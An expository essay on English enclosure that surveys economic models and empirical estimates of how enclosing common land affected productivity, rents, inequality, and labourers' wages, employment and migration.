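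The ten workers who were always in the town never used the land, but they lose 3 each, as much as everyone else, because the 30 newcomers compete for their jobs. Their employers gain 75, though they own no land. *Property rights and wages in general equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes that uses the same kind of model, concludes that town employers would have a reason to join landowners in asking the state for enclosure.

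The landowners' rent of 360 is also much larger than society's gain of 135, because most of the rent is money that workers used to receive. If the lawyers, surveyors and fences cost 200, enclosure would leave the country as a whole 65 worse off, but the landowners would still make 160.

Workers lose in the example because of who receives the land. The owners gain 435, so they could pay the workers back their 300 and still be 135 ahead. Dividing the land equally would also prevent the loss, because each worker would get a hundredth of the rent, 3.6, on top of the wage of 8, making 11.6 instead of 11. Parliament's commissioners divided land in proportion to existing property, so most labourers received none.

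Growth elsewhere can hide the loss. Suppose the town becomes more productive after enclosure, so that its wage is 6.5 + 0.1L. With private ownership, 45 people work on the land and the wage returns to its pre-enclosure level of 11. If the land had stayed open while the town improved, the wage would have risen to 13.25. A before-and-after comparison of wages would miss this loss because the wage is 11 both times.

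### Cohen and Weitzman's England

Cohen and Weitzman proved that, in their model, enclosing all the land lowers the wage, whatever the quality of the land. Workers earn their average product before enclosure and their marginal product, which is lower, afterward. If any piece of land has at least as many workers after enclosure as before, its average product has not risen, so the new wage must be below the old one. If every piece of land has fewer workers, the total harvest is smaller. All wages in the model ultimately come out of the harvest, including those of people who make goods for the landowners, so the same number of workers must live on less.

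In a numerical example with two villages and five workers, three people work in one village and two in the other under free access, and each gets 6. Moving one person to the less crowded village raises total output from 30 to 32.5, but the wage under private ownership is only 4.

Cohen and Weitzman also use the model to argue that a landlord who could charge a full rent wanted fewer workers on the land whether or not he wanted wool, and that sheep let him use the land with few workers. This reverses the usual account, in which landlords needed fewer people because they wanted wool. Their price data for 1450 to 1550, like Bradley's, counted against that account.

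Cohen and Weitzman had mainly the period from about 1450 to 1750 in mind, and thought that many parliamentary enclosures only gave legal form to changes that had already happened. Real wages did fall severely between about 1500 and 1700. Most historians attribute this to population growth, but Cohen and Weitzman objected that some of them had inferred the growth from the fall in wages and then used it to explain the same fall. They doubted that the population could have grown much faster than a quarter of a percent a year on average. That now looks too low, at least for the first part of the period, since the population grew by about 0.7 percent a year between the 1520s and about 1650. Population growth alone could therefore explain much of the fall in wages.

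Later economists found exceptions to the theory. Weitzman's proof of overcrowding covered only land of average quality or better, and de Meza and Gould (1985), in *Free access vs private ownership*, showed that poor land may attract either more or fewer workers when access is free. Baland and Francois (2003), in *Commons as Insurance and the Welfare Impact of Privatization*, report that de Meza and Gould also found that workers might gain from private ownership if owners could vary inputs other than labour. A farmer who drains a field or buys more animals, for example, may make each worker more productive. Food prices could matter too. In the example above, the land produces less after enclosure, so food would become more expensive if people could not import it. This would make farm labour more valuable, but labourers would also pay more for bread.

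### Bargaining with a farmer

Nobody bargains in these models, because there are many employers and all pay the going wage. A real parish might have only a few farmers, and a labourer with a family could not easily leave. The wage could then settle anywhere between the least the labourer would accept and the most the work was worth to the farmer.

Suppose a week's work is worth 11 shillings to a farmer, and the labourer could instead spend the week on the common cutting furze worth 3 shillings. If they split the difference, the wage is 7 shillings. If enclosure takes away the furze, the same split gives a wage of 5s. 6d. The farm produces as much as before and nobody has left the village, but the farmer keeps 1s. 6d. a week that used to go to the labourer. The wage falls even if the labourer never cut any furze, as long as the farmer had believed that he could.

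A cow strengthens the labourer's position in a different way, by letting his family hold out longer. The farmer knows that a household with no food has to accept almost any offer by the end of the week. The cow gives milk whether or not the labourer works, so in this simple calculation it doesn't change the difference that he and the farmer are splitting.

Some uses of the common may have given labourers little bargaining power because they depended on the farmer's tolerance or on hay bought from him. If a family produced some of its own food, farmers could also pay it less without driving it on to poor relief. Access to a common therefore did not always raise wages, and it helped labourers most when their employers had no control over that access.

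Edward Gibbon Wakefield advocated controlling this fallback much more openly than any English encloser is known to have done. He wrote about the British colonies, where land was plentiful and settlers preferred farming for themselves to working for wages. In the early and mid-nineteenth century, he proposed that governments take control of the "wastelands" and sell them at a "sufficient price", high enough to keep newcomers working for employers. Marx quoted this with sardonic approval, as an admission that employers needed workers without land.

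Baker and Conning (2026), in *A Model of Enclosures*, consider a company that controls all the unenclosed land in a colony. If enclosure raises productivity only a little, the company may enclose everything even when separate owners would have left it open, because displaced workers push down wages, which raises rents. The company may leave some land open when enclosure raises productivity a lot, because enclosed farms then need more workers and enclosing more land would bid up wages. No English landlord had that kind of control over the whole labour market, but landlords could still lower wages unintentionally as each enclosed his own parish for the rent.

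### The common as insurance

A common can also protect people from bad years. Baland and Francois start from the fact that only those who work on an open common get a share of what it produces. People with good jobs elsewhere stay away, while those who have lost their work go there, so the benefit reaches those who need it most without anyone having to identify them.

In another invented village of 100 people, half, chosen by luck each year, have jobs that pay 14. The other half find no work and go to the common, where the average product is 6 and the marginal product is 3. Suppose the common is now divided equally among all 100, at no cost. The unlucky half work there for a wage of 3, and everyone in the village gets 1.5 in rent.

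| | Open common | Common divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a lucky year | 14 | 15.5 |
| Income in an unlucky year | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

Dividing the common leaves the average the same but makes the bad years worse. Even if division raised the average a little, people who feared the bad years enough would still prefer to keep the common open. Baland and Francois show that even a perfectly fair division that costs nothing can leave everyone worse off, judged before they know how their luck will turn out.

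Villagers could insure one another by agreeing that the lucky will pay the unlucky, but Baland and Francois consider two reasons this might fail. In one case, courts will enforce the agreement but nobody can tell who is unlucky, so people with good prospects can claim to be poor. In the other, everyone knows who is unlucky but nothing can force the lucky to pay. An open common avoids both problems. For example, someone with a job worth 14 has no reason to pretend to be poor if that means earning 6 cutting turf instead.

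Baland and Francois draw their evidence mostly from developing countries. In the Tapajós region of the Brazilian Amazon, Pattanayak and Sills (2001) found that households made more trips to the forest to gather food and other products when their crops were riskier or had suffered a setback. For England, Baland and Francois cite Humphries and report that fuel gathered when people were idle saved a poor family 5 to 15 percent of its yearly budget.

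A common works as insurance only if people can use it when they need it. A labourer who lost his job in November could not suddenly acquire a stint and a £10 cow, but he could cut furze if the village let him. Customary use may therefore have been worth more as insurance than its low market value suggests. It gave less protection when many people lost their work at once, because they would all have been competing for the same furze.

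### English commons had rules

Weitzman's assumption of free access is a poor description of most English commons. Stints and manor courts restricted grazing, and by the end of the eighteenth century most farm labourers may have had no access. Cohen and Weitzman knew that customs were more complicated than their model. They assumed only that people roughly tended to move to villages where they could live better, and admitted that they could not prove it.

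Who loses from enclosure depends on the village's rules for access to the land. If the village admits only 60 of the 100 workers in the earlier example, those 60 share the land's output and get 14 each, while the 40 outsiders earn 8 in the town. Private owners would also employ 60 people, so enclosure leaves total output at 1,240 and the outsiders' wage at 8. The 60 commoners' income falls from 14 to 8 each, and the 360 they lose becomes the owners' rent, with no gain in efficiency.

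If the village's rules were looser and admitted 75 people to the common, those inside would get 12.5 each and those outside 9.5. Enclosure would then bring everyone down to 8, so the outsiders would lose too, though much less than the commoners. The more people the common had kept out of the labour market, the more a labourer without rights lost through lower wages. That number may have been small in a Midland village with strict stints, and was probably larger where there was a big open heath or fen.

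This example assumes the new owners farm the same way the commoners did. If they turned the ploughland into pasture, they would need fewer than 60 workers, and the outsiders' wage would fall even in the strictly run village.

### When do workers gain?

Enclosure could also make the land more productive, which Weitzman's comparison leaves out. Baker and Conning include this possibility and allow for different degrees of control over the common. In their model, workers on a completely open common keep everything it produces. After complete enclosure they receive only labour's share of output, but the output may be larger. If labour's share is α and enclosure multiplies productivity by θ, workers end up with αθ times what they had, so they gain only if θ is greater than 1/α. Baker and Conning draw their diagrams with a labour share of two-thirds, so productivity has to rise by more than half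 for workers to gain.

The threshold is lower if the common was already well regulated and someone other than the workers was collecting the rent from it.

| How the common was run | Who received its rent | Rise in productivity needed for workers to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Whoever worked there | More than 50% |
| Partly regulated (halfway) | Half to a landlord or officials, half to those working there | More than 25% |
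| Fully regulated | A landlord or officials | Any rise |
| Fully regulated | The working members | More than 50% |

English villages included people in different rows. A smallholder with a stint was rather like a working member in the last row, and would have needed a large rise in productivity to be better off. A labourer with no common rights was already living on wages alone, as in the row above, so even a modest rise in productivity could have helped him. The same enclosure could therefore have helped the labourer and hurt his smallholder neighbour.

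Baker and Conning assume that enclosure does not change labour's share of output. This assumption fits a farm that grows more corn with the same number of workers per acre better than one that replaces corn with sheep. If labour's share fell from two-thirds to a half, output would have to double before workers from an open common were as well off as before. Historians disagree about how much enclosure raised productivity, but nobody in this debate needs a figure that high to show that landowners profited.

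In the model, workers start to benefit from the enclosure of an open common when productivity rises enough for the enclosed land to employ more people per acre than the common did. Employment per acre is therefore a useful sign of whether they gained. The historian J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that enclosure increased demand for labour by making farming more intensive. Wages may well have risen in any district where he was right, but higher output would not have been enough to raise them if enclosed farms employed fewer people.

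### When is enclosure efficient?

For the country as a whole, enclosure is worthwhile if the extra output, including what displaced workers produce elsewhere, is greater than the cost. An encloser compares only the rent with the cost. He ignores what the previous users were getting from the land, which leads to too much enclosure. He also ignores part of the benefit of moving people off overcrowded land, which leads to too little.

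Baker and Conning find that, below the productivity threshold, each enclosure can make the next one more profitable. It pushes people on to the remaining commons, where earnings fall, and so labour becomes cheaper to hire. A small change in conditions can then move a district from no enclosure to complete enclosure, even if the enclosed land is less productive than before. Above the threshold, enclosed farms draw workers in and wages rise, so each enclosure makes the next one less profitable and the process may stop too early.

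The two bursts of parliamentary enclosure look a little like the first pattern, but high wartime corn prices are a simpler explanation for the second burst.

In the model, owners make efficient decisions about enclosure if the common is perfectly regulated and enclosers fully compensate everyone who was using it. Meeting only one of these conditions can make things worse. For example, better regulation makes a common more valuable, which gives owners more reason to enclose it if they don't have to compensate the other users. Many English commons were used by cottage tenants and customary users as well as owners, and these groups usually got nothing when the land was enclosed. By Baker and Conning's reasoning, wasteful enclosure was most likely where many of the users belonged to these groups, because enclosers could count the users' losses as their own gain.

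## Did enclosure raise farm output, and who received the gain?

If enclosure made the land produce more, rather than only moving income from some people to others, landowners could have compensated everyone who lost common rights and still kept a profit. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, started from the undisputed fact that landowners enclosed because they expected higher rents, and generally got them. Tenants paid more either because enclosed farms were more productive or because landlords were taking a larger share of what the farms already produced.

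### Young's two parishes

In 1808 Arthur Young compared enclosed Childersley with Hardwicke, which was still in common field. Only a hedgerow separated them, and he thought the soil "perfectly similar". Heldring and colleagues recount that wheat yields were 50 percent higher at Childersley.

Young's explanation was that an open-field farmer had to grow what his neighbours grew, like "a mere horse in a team", even if his soil suited another crop. The village's animals also mingled on the stubble, so nobody could breed them selectively, and some land was wasted on balks, the unploughed strips between holdings.

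This comparison covered only one pair of parishes, which a campaigner for enclosure had picked. Their soils were similar, but the farms may have differed in size, capital or how much land they ploughed. A farmer who sows wheat only on his best fields gets more per acre than one who ploughs everything, even if he is no better at farming. The historian Joan Thirsk also thought open-field farming was more flexible and innovative than its critics claimed.

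### Working back from rents

In *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, McCloskey (1972) used rents to estimate how much enclosure raised productivity, meaning the output from a given combination of land, labour and equipment. Unlike yield per acre, productivity cannot rise just because a farmer hires more people.

The reasoning is that tenants compete for farms, so whatever remains after they have paid for labour, seed and equipment goes to the landlord. Suppose a farm produces £100 a year, of which £30 is rent and £70 pays for everything else. After enclosure the rent doubles to £60, while wages and prices stay the same. If the farmer still spends £70 on the same inputs, the farm must now be producing £130, so productivity has risen by 30 percent. The general formula is:

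- Rise in productivity = rise in rent × rent's share of output

In 1972 McCloskey estimated the gain from enclosure at about 7 percent. In 1989 she raised her estimate to 30 percent, using contemporary reports that rents had roughly doubled, though she noted that other figures would give as little as 6.5 percent.

The formula works only if the old rent was as much as the land could earn. Suppose the tenant had been paying £30 for land worth £60 in rent, and keeping the other £30. If the landlord used enclosure to raise the rent to £60 while the farm still produced £100, the formula would give a gain of 30 percent, although the true gain would be zero.

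Allen used records of 231 farms, mainly in the Midlands and the north, that Young had collected on a tour between 1768 and 1770. He found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes, and yields were lower in the enclosed ones. He concluded that the higher rents in enclosed parishes were mainly income redistributed from tenant farmers to landlords. In later work, he found that wheat yields were 1.9 percent higher in enclosed parishes.

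Young's evidence has therefore supported both a 50 percent gain and almost no gain. Nobody knows how he chose the 231 farms, though one clue is that he met the farmers at York races. Turner wrote that Allen's result made it hard to keep any confidence in Young. Turner himself estimated that enclosure raised crop yields by about 25 percent.

### Using Parliament to isolate the cause

Comparisons between enclosed and open parishes have a deeper problem because landowners chose where to enclose. Heldring and colleagues tried to solve it with wheat yields from the tithe surveys that followed an Act of 1836. Their data covered 3,641 rural parishes, 1,163 of them enclosed by Act between 1750 and 1830. After allowing for soil, location and other differences, yields in those parishes were only about 3 percent higher than in the rest.

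They argue that this simple comparison understates the effect. Many parishes without an Act had already hedged much of their land piecemeal, so they had made some of the gains. Elmstone Hardwicke, for example, was partly hedged but counts as unenclosed.

To isolate the effect, they needed a factor that made an Act more likely but did not otherwise affect farming. They used differences between the committees that examined enclosure bills. These committees consisted mostly of local MPs and had some freedom in how strictly they applied the Commons' rules. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had succeeded, excluding the parish's own. A parish surrounded by successful petitions would probably have faced a lenient committee, whether or not it ever petitioned.

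The authors estimate that moving a parish from an area where every petition failed to one where every petition passed would raise its chance of being enclosed by Act by 58 percentage points and the natural logarithm of its wheat yield by 0.26. If committees affected wheat yields only through enclosure, an Act raised the logarithm by 0.26 ÷ 0.58, or 0.45. The authors read this as a 45 percent increase in yield, but a rise of 0.45 in a natural logarithm is an increase of 57 percent.

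They applied the same method to the Gini coefficient of land values, which is 0 if everyone's land is worth the same and 1 if one person owns it all. The average across parishes was 0.74, and an Act raised it by 0.22. *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), in which the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarizes an earlier version of the paper, gives the increase as 30 percent, because 0.22 is 30 percent of 0.74.

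| Estimated effect of an Act | Wheat yield | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +3% | +4 points |
| Main estimate | +45% | +22 points |
| Average over all parishes | +11% or +14% | +5 or +8 points |

The main estimate applies only to parishes where the decision to enclose by Act depended on how easily Parliament would grant one. These parishes probably still had much open land and a lot to gain from enclosing it. The average over all parishes also includes those that would never have petitioned because they had already enclosed most of their land.

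The last row has two figures in each column because the paper describes the average in two ways. The introduction says the average is 75 to 78 percent lower than the main estimate, which would make the gain in wheat yields about 11 percent. The appendix says this difference between parishes explains 75 to 78 percent of the gap between the simple comparison and the main estimate, which would make the gain about 14 percent. The estimates for parishes with the least to gain also rely on extrapolation beyond the data.

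### How reliable is the 45 percent?

The margin of error is wide. Under the study's most cautious assumptions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 8 percent to more than a doubling. The estimated gains for barley and oats are 19 and 15 percent, but neither is clearly different from zero.

One of the study's own checks measures enclosure by the share of a parish's land that was enclosed, rather than by whether the parish had an Act. Taken literally, the new estimates mean that enclosing a whole parish multiplied its wheat yield by more than five and raised its Gini coefficient by 1.15, on a scale that only goes from 0 to 1. These estimates are very imprecise, and they involve some extrapolation because many Acts enclosed only part of a parish. Even so, such implausible results suggest that the estimated effects of enclosure may include the effects of something else.

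Bills may have failed for reasons connected with local farming. A district dominated by a few big landowners, for example, might have got its bills through easily and also had richer tenants who grew more wheat. The authors checked for such differences and found that their measure of success in Parliament was unrelated to a parish's wealth and population in 1525, its suitability for wheat, or the number of MPs and nobles living there in 1700. These results are reassuring, but they do not directly measure how concentrated landownership was when the bills came up.

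The economic historian Summerhill raised two statistical objections in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer*, a response to an earlier version of their paper. First, neighbouring parishes resemble one another, so the data contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated parishes would, and the true margin of error may be larger. Second, he questioned using nearby parishes to predict enclosure, because an enclosure next door could have affected a parish directly, for instance by improving the roads or giving its farmers new methods to copy. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer tried leaving out the closest parishes when they calculated the success rate. The result hardly changed until they had removed about the nearest hundred, after which it fell towards zero.

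Summerhill also concluded that Allen was right that enclosure had little or no effect on yields in the Midlands, but that the Midlands don't represent England as a whole. When Heldring and colleagues drop a group of mostly Midland counties, their estimate for the remaining parishes is 50 percent. The 45 percent estimate may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in villages like those where Shaw-Taylor counted labourers' common rights.

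The surveys recorded wheat yields to value tithes, but many enclosure Acts had already abolished tithes on the land they enclosed. Where an Act had abolished only some of a parish's tithes, the survey usually covered the old enclosures and the remaining open land, but not the newly enclosed fields. Some of the yields for "enclosed" parishes may come from land that the Act did not enclose. This does not seem to explain the result, because the authors still got 46 percent after removing 150 parishes where tithes had been abolished at enclosure.

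Wheat yields, even if measured perfectly, would leave out much of what the land produced, such as the meat, milk and wool from ploughland that became pasture. If farmers put their worst ploughland down to grass, the average yield of the remaining wheat would rise without any improvement in farming. The authors found no clear change in the wheat acreage, but they accept that farmers could have moved their crops to different fields. A farmer who could now crop a field that used to lie fallow every third year would also produce more, even if the wheat yield per acre stayed the same.

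The surveys also leave out the turf, furze and milk that commoners' families got from the land. These were part of its output before enclosure, but nobody subtracted their loss from the gain in output afterward.

### Why rents imply a smaller gain

Heldring and colleagues also tracked rents on plots owned by charities. They compared each enclosed plot with plots that had not been enclosed, allowing for different trends in each county. Before enclosure, rents in the two groups had moved in much the same way. In the decade of enclosure, the enclosed plots gained about £0.25 an acre in rent, or 25 percent of the average.

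If rent was about 30 percent of farm output, McCloskey's formula gives a rise in productivity of 30 percent of 25 percent, or 7.5 percent, which is almost the same as her 1972 estimate.

A 45 percent rise in yields and a 7.5 percent rise in productivity could both be right. Suppose a farmer grew 45 percent more wheat on the same land by using 50 percent more labour, manure and equipment. If land makes up 30 percent of all inputs, total inputs rose by 35 percent and productivity by only about 7 percent. The two estimates also cover different land, and farms grew other things besides wheat. One argument for using the yield estimate is that it includes the effects of the extra effort and investment that enclosure encouraged, which makes sense if the aim is to explain how England fed a growing population. But extra labour and manure had a cost, so productivity is a better guide to how much was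 left over to compensate people who lost from enclosure.

The authors also argue that yields must have risen a good deal, or owners would not have paid so much to enclose. But an owner benefits from extra rent whether it comes from a better harvest or from the tenant's income. If enclosure cost £12 an acre, as Turner estimates, an extra £0.25 an acre in annual rent was a return of only about 2 percent, less than the interest on a mortgage. Either enclosure usually cost less than £12 an acre, or many owners expected a bigger rise in rent than they got.

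A modest productivity gain fits most of this evidence better than a very large one or none. Allen could still be right about the Midlands. If some of the extra rent came out of tenants' earnings, even 7.5 percent is too high.

### Rising rents without an Act

In *Beyond Enclosure*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Wilson (2025) studied an estate where parliamentary enclosure could not have caused higher rents. The Corbet family owned the manors of Adderley and Drayton in north Shropshire, where most land had been enclosed by the sixteenth century. Between 1787 and 1807, the average rent per acre, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 155 percent at Adderley and 129 percent at Drayton.

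Wilson found little evidence that better farming caused the rise in rents. Rents for houses in the town rose about as fast as rents for farmland. Rents began to rise sharply after Sir Corbet Corbet inherited the estate in 1783. He collected art in Rome and ran up large debts, and in 1799 a visiting archdeacon noted that his "rapacity" had made him unpopular with his tenants. The share of Adderley tenants he could evict at will rose from 47 percent in 1787 to 89 percent in 1807, and by 1800 he had replaced most of the families who had been paying the highest rents.

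The dissertation has no crop figures, so it cannot rule out that the farms became more productive. Wartime corn prices must also explain part of the increase. The surveys covered much less land in 1807 than in 1787, and some of the old rents had been kept low by leases for the tenants' lives. When such a lease ended and the landlord charged the full value, the rent jumped although the land was no better, which is the kind of transfer Allen had in mind.

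Corbet's rents rose by more than the doubling that contemporaries credited to enclosure, so those contemporaries' reports are weak evidence that enclosure raised output, at least in the war years. The 25 percent estimate is more reliable because Heldring and colleagues compared enclosed plots with others over the same decades, and a general rise in rents would have affected both groups.

### Who gained

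Landowners gained on every account, since even Allen accepted that rents rose. McCloskey assumes that wages and prices do not change, so the whole increase in output goes to landowners. If Allen is right, they also gained at their tenants' expense. Neither calculation includes what cottagers and labourers lost with the commons. In Baker and Conning's model, workers on a completely open common gain from enclosure only if productivity rises by more than 50 percent. Both McCloskey's 30 percent and the lower figure of 7.5 percent are well below that threshold, though it was lower for labourers who had no common rights to lose.

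The increase in the Gini coefficient suggests that land ownership became more concentrated. But the coefficient covers only people who owned or farmed a plot, so it leaves out labourers who did neither. Tenants with no land of their own are counted as owning nothing.

The Gini coefficient can even fall when smallholders lose all their land. In a parish where one person owns 90 acres and ten others own one acre each, all of equal value, it is 0.81. If the ten sell to the big owner and stay on as tenants, it rises to 0.91. If they sell and leave the parish, it drops to zero because only one person remains in the data. Some smallholders probably did leave, since the same study finds more migration to the industrial north from enclosed parishes.

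Records from individual villages show more clearly who lost land. At Croston in Lancashire, two landowning families received almost 600 of the common's 800 acres, and the number of farmers who owned less than five acres fell from 68 to 40. At West Haddon in Northamptonshire, the lord of the manor had 262 acres and the right to tithes before enclosure and 600 acres afterwards, while the number of landowners fell by 18 percent. At Burton Latimer, commoners with houses and cottages received about 73 acres in place of a wold that Neeson puts at 800 acres.

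Whether the gain could have covered such losses depends heavily on what enclosure cost. An extra £0.25 an acre on 1,000 acres comes to £250 a year. If all of that was new output, it equalled the yearly value of about 100 cows on the common, at Tan's £2.48 each. If the owners borrowed at 4 percent to pay for the enclosure, a cost of £3 an acre meant £120 a year in interest, which left enough to make up for about 50 cows. At £12 an acre, the interest was £480 a year, more than the whole gain.

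Robinson, a co-author of the 2024 study, suggests in a Hoover Institution essay why such payments were rare. While the losers could still block an enclosure, the winners could have offered to compensate them, but such promises are often not credible. Once Parliament could overrule the objectors, the winners no longer needed to make a convincing offer. This explanation fits small owners, who lost their veto, better than labourers and customary users, whose consent nobody had needed.

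## What happened to labourers' work, wages and living standards?

Labourers received very little of the enclosed land and none of the extra rent, but they could still have gained if the new farms offered more work or better wages. Marx thought they had lost. In *Expropriation of the Agricultural Population from the Land*, a chapter of *Capital* (1867), he wrote that the robbery of common land helped to "set free" country people for manufacturing. He meant the phrase sarcastically, because they were free to take any job only because they had nothing else to live on. A later chapter, *Reaction of the Agricultural Revolution on Industry*, added that these workers had no ties to the old craft guilds.

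Marx relied partly on Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer who opposed the merging of small farms. Price predicted that small farmers would have to work for others, and that there might be more labour "because there will be more compulsion to it". Marx also quoted a defender of enclosure who accepted that more labour might result and thought it would benefit the nation. A rise in farm employment after enclosure does not show whether labourers gained, because people also work more when they lose another source of income.

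Marx thought that the yeomanry, or independent small farmers, had disappeared by about 1750, and that labourers had lost their last common land by the 1790s. If he was right about the yeomanry, most of the parliamentary enclosure Acts came too late to drive them off the land.

### Chambers's reply

The economist Maurice Dobb restated Marx's argument in 1946, and J. D. Chambers replied in 1953. *Primitive Accumulation and Early Industrialization in Britain* (Saville, 1969) sets out Chambers's article in detail before criticising it. Chambers argued that enclosure did not empty the villages, because farmers needed people to plant hedges and dig ditches, and afterwards to work the land more intensively. But the population was growing so fast that even these farms could not employ everyone. Industry recruited the surplus, and in Chambers's view most of the people who moved to the towns and coalfields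 would have had to leave anyway.

Chambers accepted that enclosure further reduced the number of small farmers, but later writers tended to leave this out. The historian David Landes cited Chambers's article for the claim that population grew most in the areas with the most enclosure.

Some evidence supports Chambers's account of more intensive farming. Heldring and colleagues find that parishes enclosed by Act grew more turnips and were more likely to use a four-course rotation of wheat, barley, clover and turnips. This rotation replaced the fallow year with crops, and turnips needed a lot of hoeing. On the heavy Midland soils where owners turned ploughland into pasture, employment would instead have fallen. Hedging and ditching provided work mainly in the first few years after enclosure.

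### Did growing villages have enough work?

Part of Chambers's evidence was that no English county reported a fall in population at any census between 1801, when the first was taken, and 1831. These censuses came too late to show what happened during the first great burst of enclosure, in the 1760s and 1770s.

Enclosure may also have driven people away from villages whose populations grew. Suppose a village of 400 people would have grown to 550 if its common had stayed open, but grew to only 500 after enclosure. The village has 50 fewer people than it would have had without enclosure, although the census shows an increase of 100. Those who remain may also be short of work.

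The economic historian N. F. R. Crafts challenged Chambers on both points in 1978. According to *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor*, a short summary of his article, Crafts thought there was too little evidence that the extra people in enclosed villages worked on the improvements that came with enclosure. He also found that Chambers was wrong to say enclosed villages grew faster than other villages with common land. A 2021 draft by Heldring and colleagues went further and associated enclosure with significantly lower population density, but the abstract of the 2024 version omits this result.

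Estimates of farm employment partly support Chambers. Duan (2024), in *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, cites Allen's figures for men working in agriculture in England and Wales: 612,000 in 1750, 643,000 in 1800 and 985,000 in 1850. The number of men in farming as a whole therefore did not fall. But it rose by only 5 percent between 1750 and 1800, while the population grew by more than 40 percent. Most of the increase in farm workers came between 1800 and 1850, when the population doubled.

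These totals fit Chambers's view that the countryside had more people than farms could employ. They lend less support to the idea that enclosure greatly increased the demand for labour, at least before 1800. They can't show what would have happened without enclosure, because high corn prices during the wars with France would have encouraged farmers to hire more men anyway.

### Population growth and landlessness

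Saville accepted that enclosure generally increased the demand for farm labour. His main objection was that population growth explains why there were more people, but not why so many of them had no land. A labourer's child had to work for wages because the family had nothing to pass on. In France, where most peasants kept their land after the Revolution, population growth did not produce a countryside made up mainly of landless labourers.

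By the time of the early censuses, English farming was already unusual in how many labourers it had for each farmer. Chambers and G. E. Mingay had played down the contrast between a few big farmers and a mass of labourers, noting that there were only eleven labourers for every four farmers in 1831. Saville replied that this count included farmers who hired nobody. Leaving them out, England had more than five adult male labourers for every farmer.

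| County, 1831 | Farmers who hired labour | Male labourers aged 20 and over | Labourers per hiring farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedfordshire | 1,330 | 11,588 | 8.7 |
| Essex | 4,561 | 38,234 | 8.4 |
| Norfolk | 5,229 | 37,466 | 7.2 |
| Dorset | 2,243 | 14,056 | 6.3 |
| Cumberland | 3,617 | 9,010 | 2.5 |
| All England | 141,460 | 744,407 | 5.3 |

The county figures make it difficult to blame parliamentary enclosure for most of this. Bedfordshire and Essex had almost the same number of labourers per farmer, although Acts of Parliament enclosed nearly half of Bedfordshire and very little of Essex. Large farms that sold corn to the market seem to have produced a large class of wage workers with or without an Act.

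Saville agreed that the causes went back long before 1750. The statistician Gregory King estimated that in 1688 England already had 364,000 families of labourers and servants and another 400,000 of cottagers and paupers. Many of them would have lived only partly on wages. Small owners suffered from low farm prices and high taxes between 1660 and 1740, and many sold their land to bigger landowners. The Soviet historian V. M. Lavrovsky studied sixty enclosure awards from 1793 to 1815 and found that peasants of middling wealth had almost vanished even from parishes that were still open.

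Chambers and Saville were partly answering different questions. Chambers seems to have been right that parliamentary enclosure was not the main source of industrial workers, but this doesn't mean that English labourers became landless simply because there were so many of them.

### Who moved to the industrial north?

If enclosure did push people into industry, villagers should have been more likely to leave if their village was enclosed. Crafts looked for this in the 1841 census, which recorded whether people had been born in the county where they lived. He found a "small but perceptible" link between parliamentary enclosure and migration out of a county. County totals are weak evidence that enclosure caused the migration, since people could have left for other reasons, such as higher wages in a nearby town.

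Allen studied the south Midlands, where enclosure was widespread, and concluded in 1992 that its labourers did not move to the northern factories. If enclosure there put people out of work, they must have stayed in the countryside or gone elsewhere, such as London.

Heldring and colleagues used the full 1851 census, which records where each person lived and the parish where they were born. For every parish, they counted how many people born there had moved away, and how many had gone to Lancashire, Cheshire or the West Riding of Yorkshire, the centre of English industry. About 40 percent of parishes had sent nobody to these counties. About 5 percent of parishes in the sample counted as leading sources of northern migrants, meaning that an unusually high share of the people who had left them lived in the industrial north. Parishes enclosed by Act were 3 percentage points more likely to be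 in this group.

Most migrants did not go far, which complicates this apparent support for Marx. The northern industrial areas drew people mainly from neighbouring counties, as did London in the south. Parliamentary enclosure was more common in the Midlands and the north, so people leaving enclosed parishes were more likely to have an industrial district nearby. For the same reason, Allen's result could hold for the south Midlands but not for the whole country.

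Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing, even among those who had moved to the industrial north. A labourer's son who moved to Lancashire might have become a carter or a servant, or stayed in farm work. The authors conclude that enclosure pushed people off the land, but they ended up in industrial areas mainly because those areas were close.

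The 1851 census was taken decades after many parishes were enclosed. A man who left a newly enclosed village in 1775, aged twenty, would have been 96 by then. Most of the migrants in the data were the children or grandchildren of people who had lived through enclosure, and many were born after it. The results therefore show where later generations from enclosed parishes went, but not what happened to a cottager who sold his cow in the year of the award.

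Some displaced labourers may also have found manufacturing work in their own village. In 1831, the share of men employed in manufacturing averaged 3 percent, and it was about one percentage point higher in enclosed parishes than in others. Enclosed parishes were also more likely to have a textile mill in 1838. But these are again simple comparisons, and many enclosed parishes were in regions where industry was growing anyway.

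### Winter unemployment

Wages and migration do not show how often labourers were out of work. Snell (1985), in *Agricultural seasonal unemployment, the standard of living, and women's work, 1690–1860*, quotes the historian M. W. Flinn's view that changes in unemployment were probably "doomed to remain among the imponderables". Snell believed that settlement examinations, an unusual source, could reveal at least the seasonal pattern.

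Under the Poor Laws, every poor person had a legal settlement in one parish, which had to pay for their relief. When someone living elsewhere needed help or seemed likely to, magistrates questioned them under oath about where they had been born, worked and rented a home. Snell used the dates of these examinations to estimate when people lost their jobs. If a district's magistrates examined far more labourers in January than in August, for instance, work was probably much scarcer in winter.

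In the corn-growing east, Snell found that men's and women's unemployment followed similar seasonal patterns until about the middle of the eighteenth century, which suggests that both had worked in the harvest. Later, men became more likely to be out of work in winter. Women did less of the harvesting and more of the lower-paid weeding and haymaking in spring and early summer. Farmers also hired fewer servants by the year and more labourers by the day or week. Servants hired by the year received board and lodging through the winter, when day labourers might have no work or pay.

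Another chapter of Snell's book, *Enclosure and employment*, opens with Chambers's claim that employment stayed high in both enclosed and open parishes where farmers adopted the new methods. Snell argued that employment had become less secure, and that enclosure was partly responsible. Both could be right. An enclosed farm might need more days of labour over the year than the old open fields, but mostly at harvest, so it could employ more people and still leave more of them without work in winter.

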